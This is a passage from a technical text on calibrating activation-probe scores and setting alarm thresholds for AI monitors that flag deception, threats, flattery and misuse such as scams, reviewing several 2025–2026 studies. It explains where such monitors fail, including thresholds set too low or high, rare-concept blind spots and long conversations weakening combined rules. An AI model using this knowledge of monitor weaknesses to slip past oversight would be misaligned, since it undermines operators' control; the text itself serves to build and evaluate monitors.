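To check a set of probabilities, one compares them with labels from yet another sample. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the inputs into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of inputs that contain the concept, and it averages these gaps with larger bins counting for more:

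ECE = Σ (inputs in bin / all inputs) × |share with concept − average stated probability|.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. Lower is better for both.

Suppose a probe gives 100 inputs a probability of 0.9, and 70 of them contain the concept. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.2, and 30 of them contain it. The gaps between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is 0.235. Poor calibration contributes 0.025, the average squared gap, and the mixture of positives and negatives within each group contributes the other 0.21. Changing the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.21.

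A low ECE therefore doesn't mean that a probe is useful. A function that ignores the input and always outputs the base rate has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) rescaled language models' confidence in their own answers with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, and found that better calibration didn't necessarily identify more errors. They also tried rules for choosing between a model's answer and a human committee's, such as taking whichever had the higher calibrated confidence. Even with the best rule in each of 260 set-ups, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than with the better source alone. The two confidences were on a common scale, but they contained too little information for comparing them to help.

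The Brier score penalises a probe that doesn't separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it, but it is hard to compare across concepts. Always outputting the base rate π gives a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.09 for deception at a base rate of 10% and 0.001 for threats at 0.1%. A useless threat probe can therefore have a far better score than a good deception probe. Dividing each score by π(1 − π) for its concept removes this advantage.

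When a concept is rare, serious errors may also barely change the average. Say a threat probe gives a probability of 90% to 1,000 inputs out of a million, but only 100 of those 1,000 contain threats. An operator would act on these inputs, but they add only 0.0008 to the ECE. It is better to report the error among high-scoring inputs separately.

In small samples, ECE tends to overstate miscalibration because chance alone produces gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If 100 inputs fall evenly into ten bins, even perfectly calibrated probabilities have an expected ECE of about 0.10. With 1,000 inputs, the figure is about 0.03.

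### Correcting for a different base rate

A calibrated probability includes the base rate of the calibration data. Let this be π₀, and let L(s) be the likelihood ratio at score s. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the calibration data are

p₀/(1 − p₀) = π₀/(1 − π₀) × L(s).

In traffic with a base rate of π₁, the odds are

p₁/(1 − p₁) = π₁/(1 − π₁) × L(s).

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L(s). Taking logarithms, and writing logit(p) for ln(p/(1 − p)), gives

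logit(p₁) = logit(p₀) + logit(π₁) − logit(π₀).

The correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every input, so the operator doesn't need to refit anything. If half the calibration inputs for the earlier threat probe are threats, but only one in 1,000 inputs in traffic is, the correction is −6.91. This lowers the probability at a score of 3 from 98% to 5%.

The new base rate may be hard to find, and errors in it matter. If threats made up 1% of traffic instead of 0.1%, the same score would mean a probability of 36%. One way to estimate a base rate without labelling traffic is to count how many inputs the probe flags:

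π₁ = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

At a threshold of 3, the threat probe has a detection rate of 15.9% and a false-positive rate of 0.135%. If 0.1% of inputs contain threats, it flags 0.151% of traffic, and about 89% of those flags are false. If the operator estimates the false-positive rate at 0.145% instead of 0.135%, the base rate calculated from the flagged share falls from 0.1% to 0.04%. For rare concepts, it is safer to estimate the base rate by labeling some of the flagged inputs.

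The correction also assumes that L(s) stays the same, which means that positives in the new data score like the old positives, and negatives like the old negatives. A study of one concept across several datasets shows what can happen otherwise. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a logistic regression probe to predict whether a reasoning model's answer is correct, using the activation just before the answer. The training data came from 10,000 questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia. They then tested the probe on 1,000 questions from each of four collections, with ten answers per question, and compared it with the confidence that the model stated in words. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

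| Questions | Correct answers | ECE of probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.015 | 0.178 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.014 | 0.529 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.078 | 0.436 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.075 | 0.661 |

The base rate of correct answers fell from 73% on TriviaQA to 27% on EntityQuestions. Correcting for this drop would have subtracted 2.0 from all the log-odds, turning a probability of 50% into 12%. But the uncorrected probabilities were off by only 1.4 percentage points on average, so the correction would have made them much less accurate. They were probably accurate without it because EntityQuestions contains more questions that the model can't answer, and these already get low scores.

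The correction is right when a concept becomes rarer but its examples look the same, and wrong when the inputs change in a way that the scores already reflect. A small labelled sample from the new data can show which case fits better.

The result for SimpleQA is weaker than it looks. ECE is at least as large as the gap between the average stated probability and the base rate, and can equal it. An ECE of 0.075 is therefore compatible with an average stated probability of 14%, more than twice the base rate of 6.6%.

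Xi and colleagues also applied the TriviaQA probe to the mathematics problems in MATH-500. The probe's ranking of answers carried over, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. AUROC alone would not have revealed this, because it measures only ranking. Fitting a new Platt curve to some labelled mathematics answers might recalibrate the probabilities, though no calibrator could have restored the ranking if it had been lost.

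Even where the probabilities were accurate, they mostly reflected which questions the model could answer. Among several answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was only 0.65. The probe could therefore assign a question's answers probabilities of around 70%, and be right on average, while barely distinguishing the correct ones.

### Medical questions in four styles of writing

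Calibration can fail even when the facts stay the same and only the wording changes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained logistic regression probes to tell correct answers to medical questions from incorrect ones in four language models. The training data covered 400 facts in textbook style, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The test used other facts, with every question and answer in four registers, or styles of writing. The average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook statements and about 0.095 lower on the other registers. The ECE, averaged over the four models, was as follows:

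| Register | Raw | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

The interpretation of the last three rows depends on whether Mishra and colleagues refitted the calibrators for each register. They describe fitting them on half of the held-out textbook statements (about 100) and then running "the same protocol" across all four registers, which could mean either refitting the calibrators or reusing the textbook ones. They probably didn't refit them. In each register, half of the statements are correct, so a calibrator fitted to patient-style statements could get an ECE near zero by giving every statement a probability of about 50%. An isotonic ECE of 0.318 would therefore be very surprising after refitting, but it is plausible for a curve fitted to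 textbook statements and applied to other writing. If they didn't refit, these rows measure how well the textbook calibrators transfer to other registers, and the Platt curve transferred much better than the isotonic one.

Mishra and colleagues point out that after Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and register had an ECE below 0.05, a common standard for good calibration. But with only about 100 test statements, even perfectly calibrated probabilities could easily have an ECE above that. The textbook results of 0.086 and 0.094 are about what chance alone would produce, while most of the other values are too high for chance to explain.

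The raw probabilities were probably so poor because the probes had between 2,304 and 4,096 weights but only 800 training statements. A probe with that many weights can separate so few statements perfectly, which pushes most of its probabilities close to 0 or 1. The TriviaQA probe had far more training data, which may be why it needed no separate calibrator.

Calibration can't correct a wrong ranking, as one of the errors shows. For a statistics question about p-values, the raw probability of being correct was 1.000 for the wrong answer and 0.003 for the right one. Platt scaling made these less extreme, at 0.795 and 0.249, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

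### Calibrating many concepts

Studies with many concepts are rarer, and none of the following measures directly whether equal probabilities are equally reliable for different concepts.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for six emotions, six genres and six arbitrary concepts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After each sentence of a story, they asked the model to rate how well a concept applied from 0 to 10, then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. The probes predicted these ratings from the model's activations on the story, without the rating question. Their predictions had a systematic bias, which isotonic regression largely corrected. On 500 new stories, the root mean square error was 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for the arbitrary concepts.

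This puts happiness and sadness on a common scale, but the scale isn't one of probabilities. A calibrated score of 0.7 predicts that the model would give a rating of about 7, not that 70% of such stories are happy. Bigelow and colleagues also calibrated the probes on the training stories, which can make a probe look more reliable than it is. The errors on new stories suggest that this did little harm.

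*Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calibrated scores for 64 concepts in generated images, including identities, copyrighted content and unsafe content. The scores were CLIP cosine similarities for pictures from three versions of Stable Diffusion, not readings of the generator's activations. For each concept, people labelled 60 pictures as showing it or not. Half came from ordinary prompts and half from learned embeddings, which are special tokens that stand for a concept.

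Xu and colleagues fitted one Platt curve and one isotonic curve for each of these two kinds of input, using 70% of the labels, and tested them on six groups of 192 other pictures. The ranges over the six groups were:

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.091–0.176 | 0.151–0.214 |
| Platt | 0.057–0.107 | 0.139–0.190 |
| Isotonic | 0.039–0.081 | 0.132–0.181 |

Isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling in all six groups, the reverse of the medical result. Each curve had 1,344 labels here, compared with about 100 in the medical case, which fits the rule of thumb. Calibration also changed decisions, with isotonic regression moving 16.9% of the pictures in one group across a threshold of 0.60.

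But all 64 concepts shared each curve, so these results don't show that any one concept was well calibrated. Suppose a cosine of 0.25 means an 80% chance of one concept and a 20% chance of another. If both are equally common at that score, a shared curve outputs 50% for each, and the pooled ECE is zero even though both probabilities are off by 30 points. Errors like this are likely with CLIP, whose cosines had clearly different ranges for birds and monuments. The study had an average of three test pictures per concept in each group, too few to detect such errors.

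When exactly one of several labels applies, a single calibrator can handle all of them together. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, did this for statements that are true, false or neither. The last group consists of claims about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Their probe produces a list r of three raw scores, one per class, and the calibrated probability of class k is

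πₖ = exp(βₖ·r + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ·r + bⱼ).

Each class has three weights β and an offset b. If the exponents for true, false and neither are 2, 1 and −1, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. Dividing each exponential by the sum of all three makes the probabilities add up to 1, which three separate Platt curves wouldn't guarantee. For each of 12 language models and three subject areas, Dies and colleagues fitted the calibrator on 1,327 to 1,628 statements about entities that didn't appear in the training data.

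The base-rate correction also works here if we add the logarithm of (new share / old share) to each class's exponent before dividing. If invented cities make up a quarter of the calibration data but 1% of traffic, the exponent for "neither" changes by ln(0.01/0.25), or −3.2.

This method would be wrong for deception and threats, because an input can contain both. Forcing their probabilities to add up to 1 would lower the probability of deception whenever a threat was also present. Concepts that can occur together need separate calibrators.

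### Concepts with few labels

An operator with hundreds of concepts may have only a handful of positives for some of them. Plentiful, normally distributed background scores can make up for much of this shortage. After z-scoring against inputs without the concept, the average score of the positives estimates d′, and d′ and the base rate are enough to convert any score into log-odds. With ten positives and a true d′ of 2, the standard error of d′ is 1/√10, or 0.32. At a score of 3 and a base rate of 10%, the estimated probability would then typically lie between 81% and 89%. A Platt curve would need about 700 labels to be as precise. This advantage comes entirely from assuming that positive and background scores are both normally distributed with equal spread, so it disappears if the scores have heavy tails or the positives are more spread out than the background.

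Another option is to borrow information from other concepts. Xu and colleagues went all the way by using one curve for everything, which was understandable with 21 labels per concept for each kind of input. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each concept its own curve but pulls it towards the average:

pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average over concepts,

w = τ² / (τ² + se²).

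Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values across concepts, and se is the standard error of the concept's own estimate. Suppose the average Platt slope is 1.8, τ is 0.6, and a new concept has an estimated slope of 3.0 with a standard error of 0.9. Then w is 0.31 and the pooled slope is 2.2. With ten times as many labels, the standard error falls to 0.28 and w rises to 0.82, so the pooled slope moves closer to the concept's own estimate, at 2.8.

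Pooling makes sense only if the curves are already comparable. The operator should z-score each concept's raw scores, because otherwise the slopes depend on the arbitrary length of w. All the curves should also be converted to the same base rate, or pooling would pull a rare concept's offset towards that of a common one. Even then, pooling can harm unusual concepts. If a probe is much weaker than the others, pooling makes its curve too steep, so its high scores get probabilities that are too high. None of these studies tests partial pooling on concept probes, so its benefit for them is still a conjecture.

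### What the probability refers to

A calibrated truth probe's output of 80% doesn't necessarily mean that the model is 80% sure. Dies and colleagues, who use such probabilities to study a model's beliefs, acknowledge this. A calibrator fitted to facts estimates how often claims with a given score are true. Suppose a model is completely certain of 100 claims, 20 of which are false, and a probe measures that certainty perfectly. All 100 claims get the same score, so each gets a calibrated probability of 80% rather than 100%.

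Another reason for caution is that probabilities from separately calibrated probes can be inconsistent with each other. In the same study, Dies and colleagues calibrated a separate probe on conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". In the logic they adopt, such a statement can't be more probable than P, and there are three similar constraints. At most 0.21% of the pairs they tested satisfied all four exactly. The violations were mostly small, with median adjustments of 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points depending on the subject. They could come from inconsistent beliefs in the model or simply from fitting the two probes separately, and we can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

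Bigelow and colleagues used the model's own ratings as labels, which ties the target more closely to the model, but those ratings may not reflect what the model believes. Xi and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether it will commit to an answer than of whether the answer is right.

This objection matters little for many monitors. If the operator wants to know whether a medical answer is wrong, the frequency of wrong answers is the right target, whatever the model believes. The objection does matter for deception, because a false statement that the model believes is a mistake, not a lie. Calibrating a deception probe on true and false statements would give the probability that a statement is false rather than the probability that the model is lying.

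The quality of the labels matters as well. Xu and colleagues give a formula for a judge who mislabels a share η of positives and the same share of negatives. If the true frequency is R, the frequency in the labels is

(1 − 2η)R + η.

With an η of 5%, inputs that certainly contain the concept get positive labels only 95% of the time. This becomes a problem when the operator corrects for a low base rate. Suppose a calibrator fits such labels exactly, on data that is half threats. Its highest output is 95%, or log-odds of 2.94. In traffic where one input in 1,000 is a threat, the correction of −6.91 lowers this maximum to 1.9%, even for an unmistakable threat.

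## Setting thresholds for many concepts at once

A monitor that stops conversations or sends them to a reviewer needs a threshold for each concept, even if its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The common rules for choosing thresholds can give very different results, as the deception, threat and flattery probes from earlier show. On all three probes, inputs without the concept score N(0,1). Deceptive inputs and threats score N(2,1), and flattering inputs score N(1,1). The base rates are 10% for deception and flattery and 0.1% for threats.

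The simplest rule is to set each probe's threshold at the midpoint between its average positive score and its average negative score. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to measure the accuracy of probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The midpoint adapts to each probe's scale, which matters for these probes because their scores vary widely. In one experiment, the toxicity score was about 103 and the truthfulness score about 42 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.43 and 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B.

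Another rule maximises F1, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × positives flagged / (all inputs flagged + all positives).

Flagging one more input with probability p of containing the concept adds an average of 2p to the numerator of this fraction and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold is therefore where the probability of the concept equals half the F1 at that threshold.

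An operator can also fix the false-positive rate, which takes only background inputs, or minimise the expected cost of errors. Flagging an input costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm on average, and ignoring it costs p × the cost of a missed case. Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case).

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a probability of 20%. Here are the thresholds that each rule gives:

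| Rule | Concept | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Probability at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Deception | 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 10% |
| | Threat | 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 0.1% |
| | Flattery | 0.50 | 31% | 69% | 10% |
| Maximum F1 | Deception | 1.69 | 4.6% | 62% | 31% |
| | Threat | 3.12 | 0.09% | 13% | 6.5% |
| | Flattery | 1.12 | 13% | 45% | 17% |
| 1% false positives | Deception | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 61% |
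| | Threat | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 1.4% |
| | Flattery | 2.33 | 1% | 9% | 41% |
| Minimum cost | Deception | 1.41 | 8.0% | 72% | 20% |
| | Threat | 3.76 | 0.01% | 4% | 20% |
| | Flattery | 1.31 | 9.5% | 38% | 20% |

The midpoint rule puts every concept's threshold at the same position along its gap. Fixing the false-positive rate makes scores above the threshold equally rare among each concept's negatives, and minimising cost makes each concept equally probable at its threshold. These three rules correspond to the three senses in which scores can match, so an operator who picks one of them also picks a sense. Maximising F1 equalises nothing across concepts. F1 itself still differs: it is 0.61 for deception, 0.34 for flattery and 0.13 for threats.

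F1 also depends on the base rate in the data used to choose the threshold. If half the examples were threats, the best threshold for the threat probe would be 0.84 instead of 3.12. At that threshold, the probe would flag 20% of harmless inputs in real traffic.

Equal false-positive rates waste reviewers' time if every real case matters equally. With the 1% thresholds, the three probes raise about 75 alarms per 1,000 inputs, of which 47 are real. Flagging everything with a probability above 48% instead gives the same number of alarms, of which 53 are real. But the share of threats detected falls from 37% to 0.8%, because threats are so rare that almost no input scores high enough to make one likely. An operator who finds this unacceptable presumably thinks a missed threat is worse than a missed lie, and can weight missed threats more heavily. If a missed threat is 100 times worse, the minimum-cost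 threshold for threats drops from 3.76 to 1.46, and the probe catches 71% of them.

### Certifying a false-positive rate

The table assumes we know the score distributions. In practice, an operator estimates the threshold from a sample of negatives, and a small sample can easily give a threshold that is too low. Suppose the operator has 100 negatives and sets the threshold at the sixth-highest score, so that exactly five of them score above it. There is then a 62% chance that the true false-positive rate is above 5%.

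Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, describes a rule that limits this risk without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. It sorts the scores of m independent negatives, takes the r-th highest as the threshold and flags only inputs that score strictly higher. The operator chooses r so that the true false-positive rate is at most α, except with a small probability δ. (Here δ is the allowed chance of error, not the difference between class means.)

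To see how r depends on m, let q be the unknown score that exactly a share α of all negatives exceed. The true false-positive rate is above α only if the threshold falls below q. For the r-th highest score to fall below q, fewer than r of the m negatives can be above q. Each negative is above q with probability α, so the chance of this is a sum of binomial probabilities:

chance of error = Σ C(m, k) αᵏ (1 − α)^(m−k), for k from 0 to r − 1,

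where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m negatives. The rule takes the largest r for which this sum is at most δ. With 100 negatives and α and δ both 5%, the sum is 0.6% for r = 1, 3.7% for r = 2 and 11.8% for r = 3, so the threshold is the second-highest score.

The strictest choice is r = 1, the highest score in the sample. It fails only if all m negatives are below q, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. Requiring (1 − α)^m ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives m log(1 − α) ≤ log δ. Since log(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

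m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Certifying a false-positive rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 negatives. The minimum is 59 for 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. With fewer negatives, no score in the sample is high enough, and the rule returns no threshold. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms, but reporting its false-positive rate as zero would be wrong. One of the four benchmarks on which Gao tested such thresholds had too few negatives even for 10%.

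Using more negatives than the minimum raises the detection rate. With 100 negatives, the certified 5% threshold has a true false-positive rate of about 2% on average. The deception probe would detect about 48% of cases at that rate, compared with 64% at exactly 5%. With 1,000 negatives, the rule can use the 39th-highest score as the threshold, which raises the detection rate to about 59%.

Ties don't invalidate the certification, because an input that equals the threshold doesn't raise an alarm. However, the negatives must be independent and come from the same distribution as future traffic, so fifty-nine tokens from one conversation don't qualify. The empirical p-values described earlier needed only exchangeability, because they control the error rate on average over all the backgrounds an operator might have drawn. Certification needs the stronger assumption because it applies to the one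 threshold that the operator will actually use.

The guarantee also covers only one concept at a time, as Gao points out for subgroups of the data. With 23 concepts, each certified at 95% confidence on its own sample, the chance that at least one misses its target can be as high as 69%. Dividing δ by 23 makes the operator 95% confident in all the thresholds at once, and raises the minimum sample size for a 5% rate only from 59 to 120. For 1,000 concepts, the minimum is 194. Even if all 1,000 thresholds are valid, together they still raise many false alarms, as the discussion of multiple testing showed.

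### Many readings of one conversation

A monitor may read the same conversation at every message or every token, and any of these readings can raise an alarm. If each of n readings has a false-positive rate p and they are independent, a harmless conversation gets through without an alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 5% per reading, this is 23% for five readings, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

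Readings of one conversation are rarely independent. If ten readings each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the conversation is 5% when all ten always agree, and 50% when no two ever raise a false alarm together. Gao concludes that the false alarm rate per reading doesn't determine the rate per conversation, however much data one has on single readings.

Scores for two concepts can be equally rare among messages but not among conversations. Suppose two probes each flag 5% of harmless messages. The first responds to the topic, so it flags either every message in a conversation or none. The second responds to odd turns of phrase, which are scattered at random. If conversations are ten messages long and a reviewer sees every conversation with a flagged message, the first probe sends the reviewer 5% of harmless conversations and the second sends 40%.

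The remedy is to decide what counts as one case before choosing the threshold. If an alarm stops a whole conversation, the operator should take the highest score in each harmless conversation and use these maxima as the negatives. The certified threshold then applies to whole conversations, so a ten-message conversation counts once instead of ten times. If a conversation has ten independent readings that follow a standard normal distribution, a 5% false-alarm rate per conversation means about 0.5% per reading, which raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.57. This threshold will be too low if later conversations are longer than those in the sample.

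Taking the maximum score across tokens works well for detection if the threshold is high enough. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that many of the image or text tokens that belong to a concept score no higher than tokens that don't. On OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs with labelled materials, only about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens, even at the best layers. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that level.

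Goldberg and colleagues therefore counted a concept as present if its highest token score passed a threshold, which they chose separately for each concept to maximise F1 on validation data. They compared this with averaging the tokens, using the last token, using a random one, using an embedding of the whole input, and asking the model directly. These are the F1 scores for linear probes in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct:

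| Dataset | Highest token | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Pascal (objects) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GoEmotions (online comments) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

They then tried thresholds that passed different fractions of the concept's own tokens. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of these tokens passed. Lower thresholds included more of the concept's tokens, but also too many unrelated ones.

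The compounding formula gives a rough idea of why such a strict threshold works. Take an image with 250 tokens, of which a dog covers 50. If each dog token independently has a 10% chance of passing, at least one passes 99.5% of the time, so a lower threshold would barely improve detection. It would also raise more false alarms, because an image without a dog has 250 chances to produce one. Even if only one unrelated token in 1,000 passes, 22% of such images get flagged. For a ball that covers five tokens, the same 10% gives a detection rate of only 41%, so a small object may need a lower threshold than a large one. Goldberg and colleagues found that the best share varies between concepts and leave the reason open, but object size could be part of it.

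They also tried setting each concept's threshold so that exactly 10% of its own tokens pass. This beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets and performed nearly as well as individually tuned thresholds. It is a convenient default, but it fixes the detection rate per token, and the false-positive rate can still differ between concepts. It also requires examples with labelled tokens. For concepts taken from sparse autoencoders, changing the percentage made little difference, probably because those features are already inactive on most tokens.

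Goldberg and colleagues attribute the few very high scores to attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. Some heads make tokens with high scores on a concept attend to each other and then add more of the concept's direction to them. They prove that if the scores are already skewed upwards, this widens the gaps among the highest scores fastest. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, removing such heads shrank the gap between the scores of top and typical tokens more than removing random heads did.

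### Joining concepts in rules

Some kinds of misuse combine concepts that are harmless on their own. For example, talking about taxes is harmless, but a model that makes threats about taxes may be running a scam. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects 23 such concepts in a language model's activations and combines them with AND and OR.

To collect training data, the researchers had the model revise short texts while thinking about one concept, such as making a threat, and recorded its activations. They then trained a small recurrent network rather than a linear probe. The network outputs a separate probability for every concept at each token. A concept counts as present if its probability passes the concept's threshold at any token in a window, usually the whole conversation. The rules combine these yes-or-no results.

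Rozenfeld and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on 50 held-out conversations for each kind of misuse and 20 checked dialogues for each concept. They say they analyzed detection rates against false-positive rates, which is compatible with several of the rules above. Twenty dialogues is a small sample. If they all contain the concept and the true detection rate is 90%, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

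The system was tested in Mistral-7B on nine kinds of misuse, each with 100 conversations that broke the rule and 500 harmless ones on closely related topics. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations that the monitor doesn't flag.

| Misuse | Rule | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | creating content AND (telling the user to click OR asking for information OR personal information) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
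| SQL injection | writing a database query AND faulty query syntax | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Feeding delusions | conspiracy talk AND (emotional engagement OR posing as human OR sycophancy) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | creating content AND LGBTQ+ topics AND (threat OR hate speech) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Election propaganda | creating content AND electoral politics | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Racist content | creating content AND ethnic identity AND (threat OR hate speech) | 0.99 | 0.00 |
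| Tax scam | threat AND taxation | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Romance scam | emotional engagement AND (any instruction to the user OR payment tools) AND (building trust OR posing as human) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Online shopping scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any instruction to the user | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Splitting misuse into concepts seems to help, since a classifier trained on whole categories of misuse had a lower average balanced accuracy (0.92 against 0.96) and a false-positive rate of 0.35 on phishing. But GPT-4.1 wrote the training texts, the calibration conversations and the test conversations, so the thresholds were tested on little that was new. The false-positive rates also vary within the paper. For the shopping scam, the rate is 0.00 in the main comparison, 0.04 in a comparison with GPT-4 and 0.14 in a comparison of two kinds of activations.

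On ordinary conversations, the false-positive rate was 0.088 for UltraChat, a collection of chats with an assistant, and 0.008 for DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues. If one conversation in 1,000 were misuse and the monitor caught 94% of those, about one alarm in ten would be real at the lower rate and one in a hundred at the higher. Part of the difference in rates may arise because people often ask an assistant to write something, and four of the nine rules include creating content as a condition. When a chat does involve creating content, whether one of those rules raises a false alarm depends entirely on its other conditions.

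### One bad threshold in a rule

Suppose a rule joins two concepts, A and B. At their proper thresholds, each probe flags 5% of harmless conversations and 95% of real cases. For normally distributed scores of equal spread, this means that the class means are 3.29 standard deviations apart and the threshold is in the middle. Now move A's threshold down to the harmless mean or up to the mean of the real cases. If the two probes' errors are independent and real cases contain both concepts, the rule's error rates are as follows:

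| Threshold for A | AND: false positives | AND: detection | OR: false positives | OR: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 2.5% | 95% | 52.5% | 100% |
| Correct | 0.25% | 90% | 9.75% | 99.8% |
| Too high | 0.003% | 47.5% | 5.05% | 97.5% |

If A's threshold is too low, an AND rule still limits false positives because B's score must also pass its threshold. If A's threshold is too high, the AND rule loses half its detections. An OR rule can still detect cases through B when A's threshold is too high, but it produces more false positives when that threshold is too low. Its good detection rate in the last row also depends on real cases containing both concepts. If a case contains only A, the OR rule detects it 95% of the time with the correct threshold and 52.5% of the time with the high one.

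GAVEL has one threshold per concept, even though rules can use the same concept differently. The tax rule requires both the threat concept and another concept, while the rule for racist content accepts threat as an alternative to hate speech. Raising the threat threshold would make the tax rule miss many real cases, but might hardly change the other rule. This suggests setting thresholds for each rule rather than for each concept, although that would lose some of the convenience of a shared vocabulary.

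The AND rule's 0.25% false-positive rate depends on the optimistic assumption that the probes fire independently. A harmless conversation about late tax returns does contain taxation, so only the threat probe can prevent a false alarm. In such conversations, the rule's false-positive rate is close to 5%, or about 50% if the threat threshold is too low.

Long conversations weaken AND rules too, because each concept needs to appear only once, and the two can be far apart. If each of two probes independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm per exchange, both will raise a false alarm at some point in 0.9% of ten-exchange conversations and 11% of forty-exchange conversations. The conversations in GAVEL's tests had 7 to 18 exchanges. Requiring both concepts to appear within a shorter window would limit the problem, but it would miss scams that build up slowly.

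Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a continuous score for AND rules, the geometric mean of the concepts' probabilities, so that an operator can adjust a whole rule at once. But this score again requires probabilities to be comparable across concepts. Suppose a rule requires concepts A and B, with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.2. A conversation with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.21 satisfies the rule and scores 0.44, while one with 0.85 and 0.25 fails the rule but scores 0.46. A probability of 0.5 contributes equally to the geometric mean for either concept, even though it is below A's threshold and above B's.

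*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) handles this by subtracting each concept's threshold before applying any logic. If a is a concept's score and τ its threshold, the rules receive

max(a − τ, 0).

After the subtraction, a positive number means that the concept is present, whatever the original scale. This is enough for rules that depend only on whether each concept is present, such as one that infers the Golden Gate Bridge from the concepts of a bridge, San Francisco and the USA. Like baseline subtraction, it doesn't make the sizes of the resulting numbers comparable across concepts.

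Helff and colleagues choose each τ to maximise balanced accuracy on labelled tokens. If the scores in the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, this τ is the midpoint between the class means, so it also doesn't depend on how rare the concept is. Without labels, τ defaults to zero. The scores come from sparse autoencoder features, which are zero on most tokens, so this default flags every token on which the feature is active. Some features are active far more often than others, so their false-positive rates at zero will also differ.

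For whole passages, the method by default averages a concept's token scores and then subtracts the same τ. Averaging can miss a concept that is present, which is the opposite error from taking the maximum. If τ is 2 and one token in a twenty-token passage scores 10 while the rest score zero, that token is clearly above the threshold, but the passage averages 0.5, so the concept counts as absent.

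## Predicting whether a probe's ranking carries over

A threshold can be useful on new data only if the probe still tends to score inputs with the concept above inputs without it. Suppose an operator moves a deception probe to a new dataset, where the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow bell curves of equal width, but deceptive replies score one standard deviation lower on average. Then d′ is −1 and the AUROC is 0.24. A threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would catch only 0.4% of the deceptive replies, while flagging 5% of all replies at random would catch about 5% of them. If d′ were zero, every threshold would flag the same share of both classes.

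Whether the ranking carries over depends on the probe's direction. One way to study this is to compare that direction with the direction of a probe trained on the new data, but the ordinary cosine is a poor measure of their similarity.

### Weighting the cosine by the data

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity between two probe directions u and v is

uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv)),

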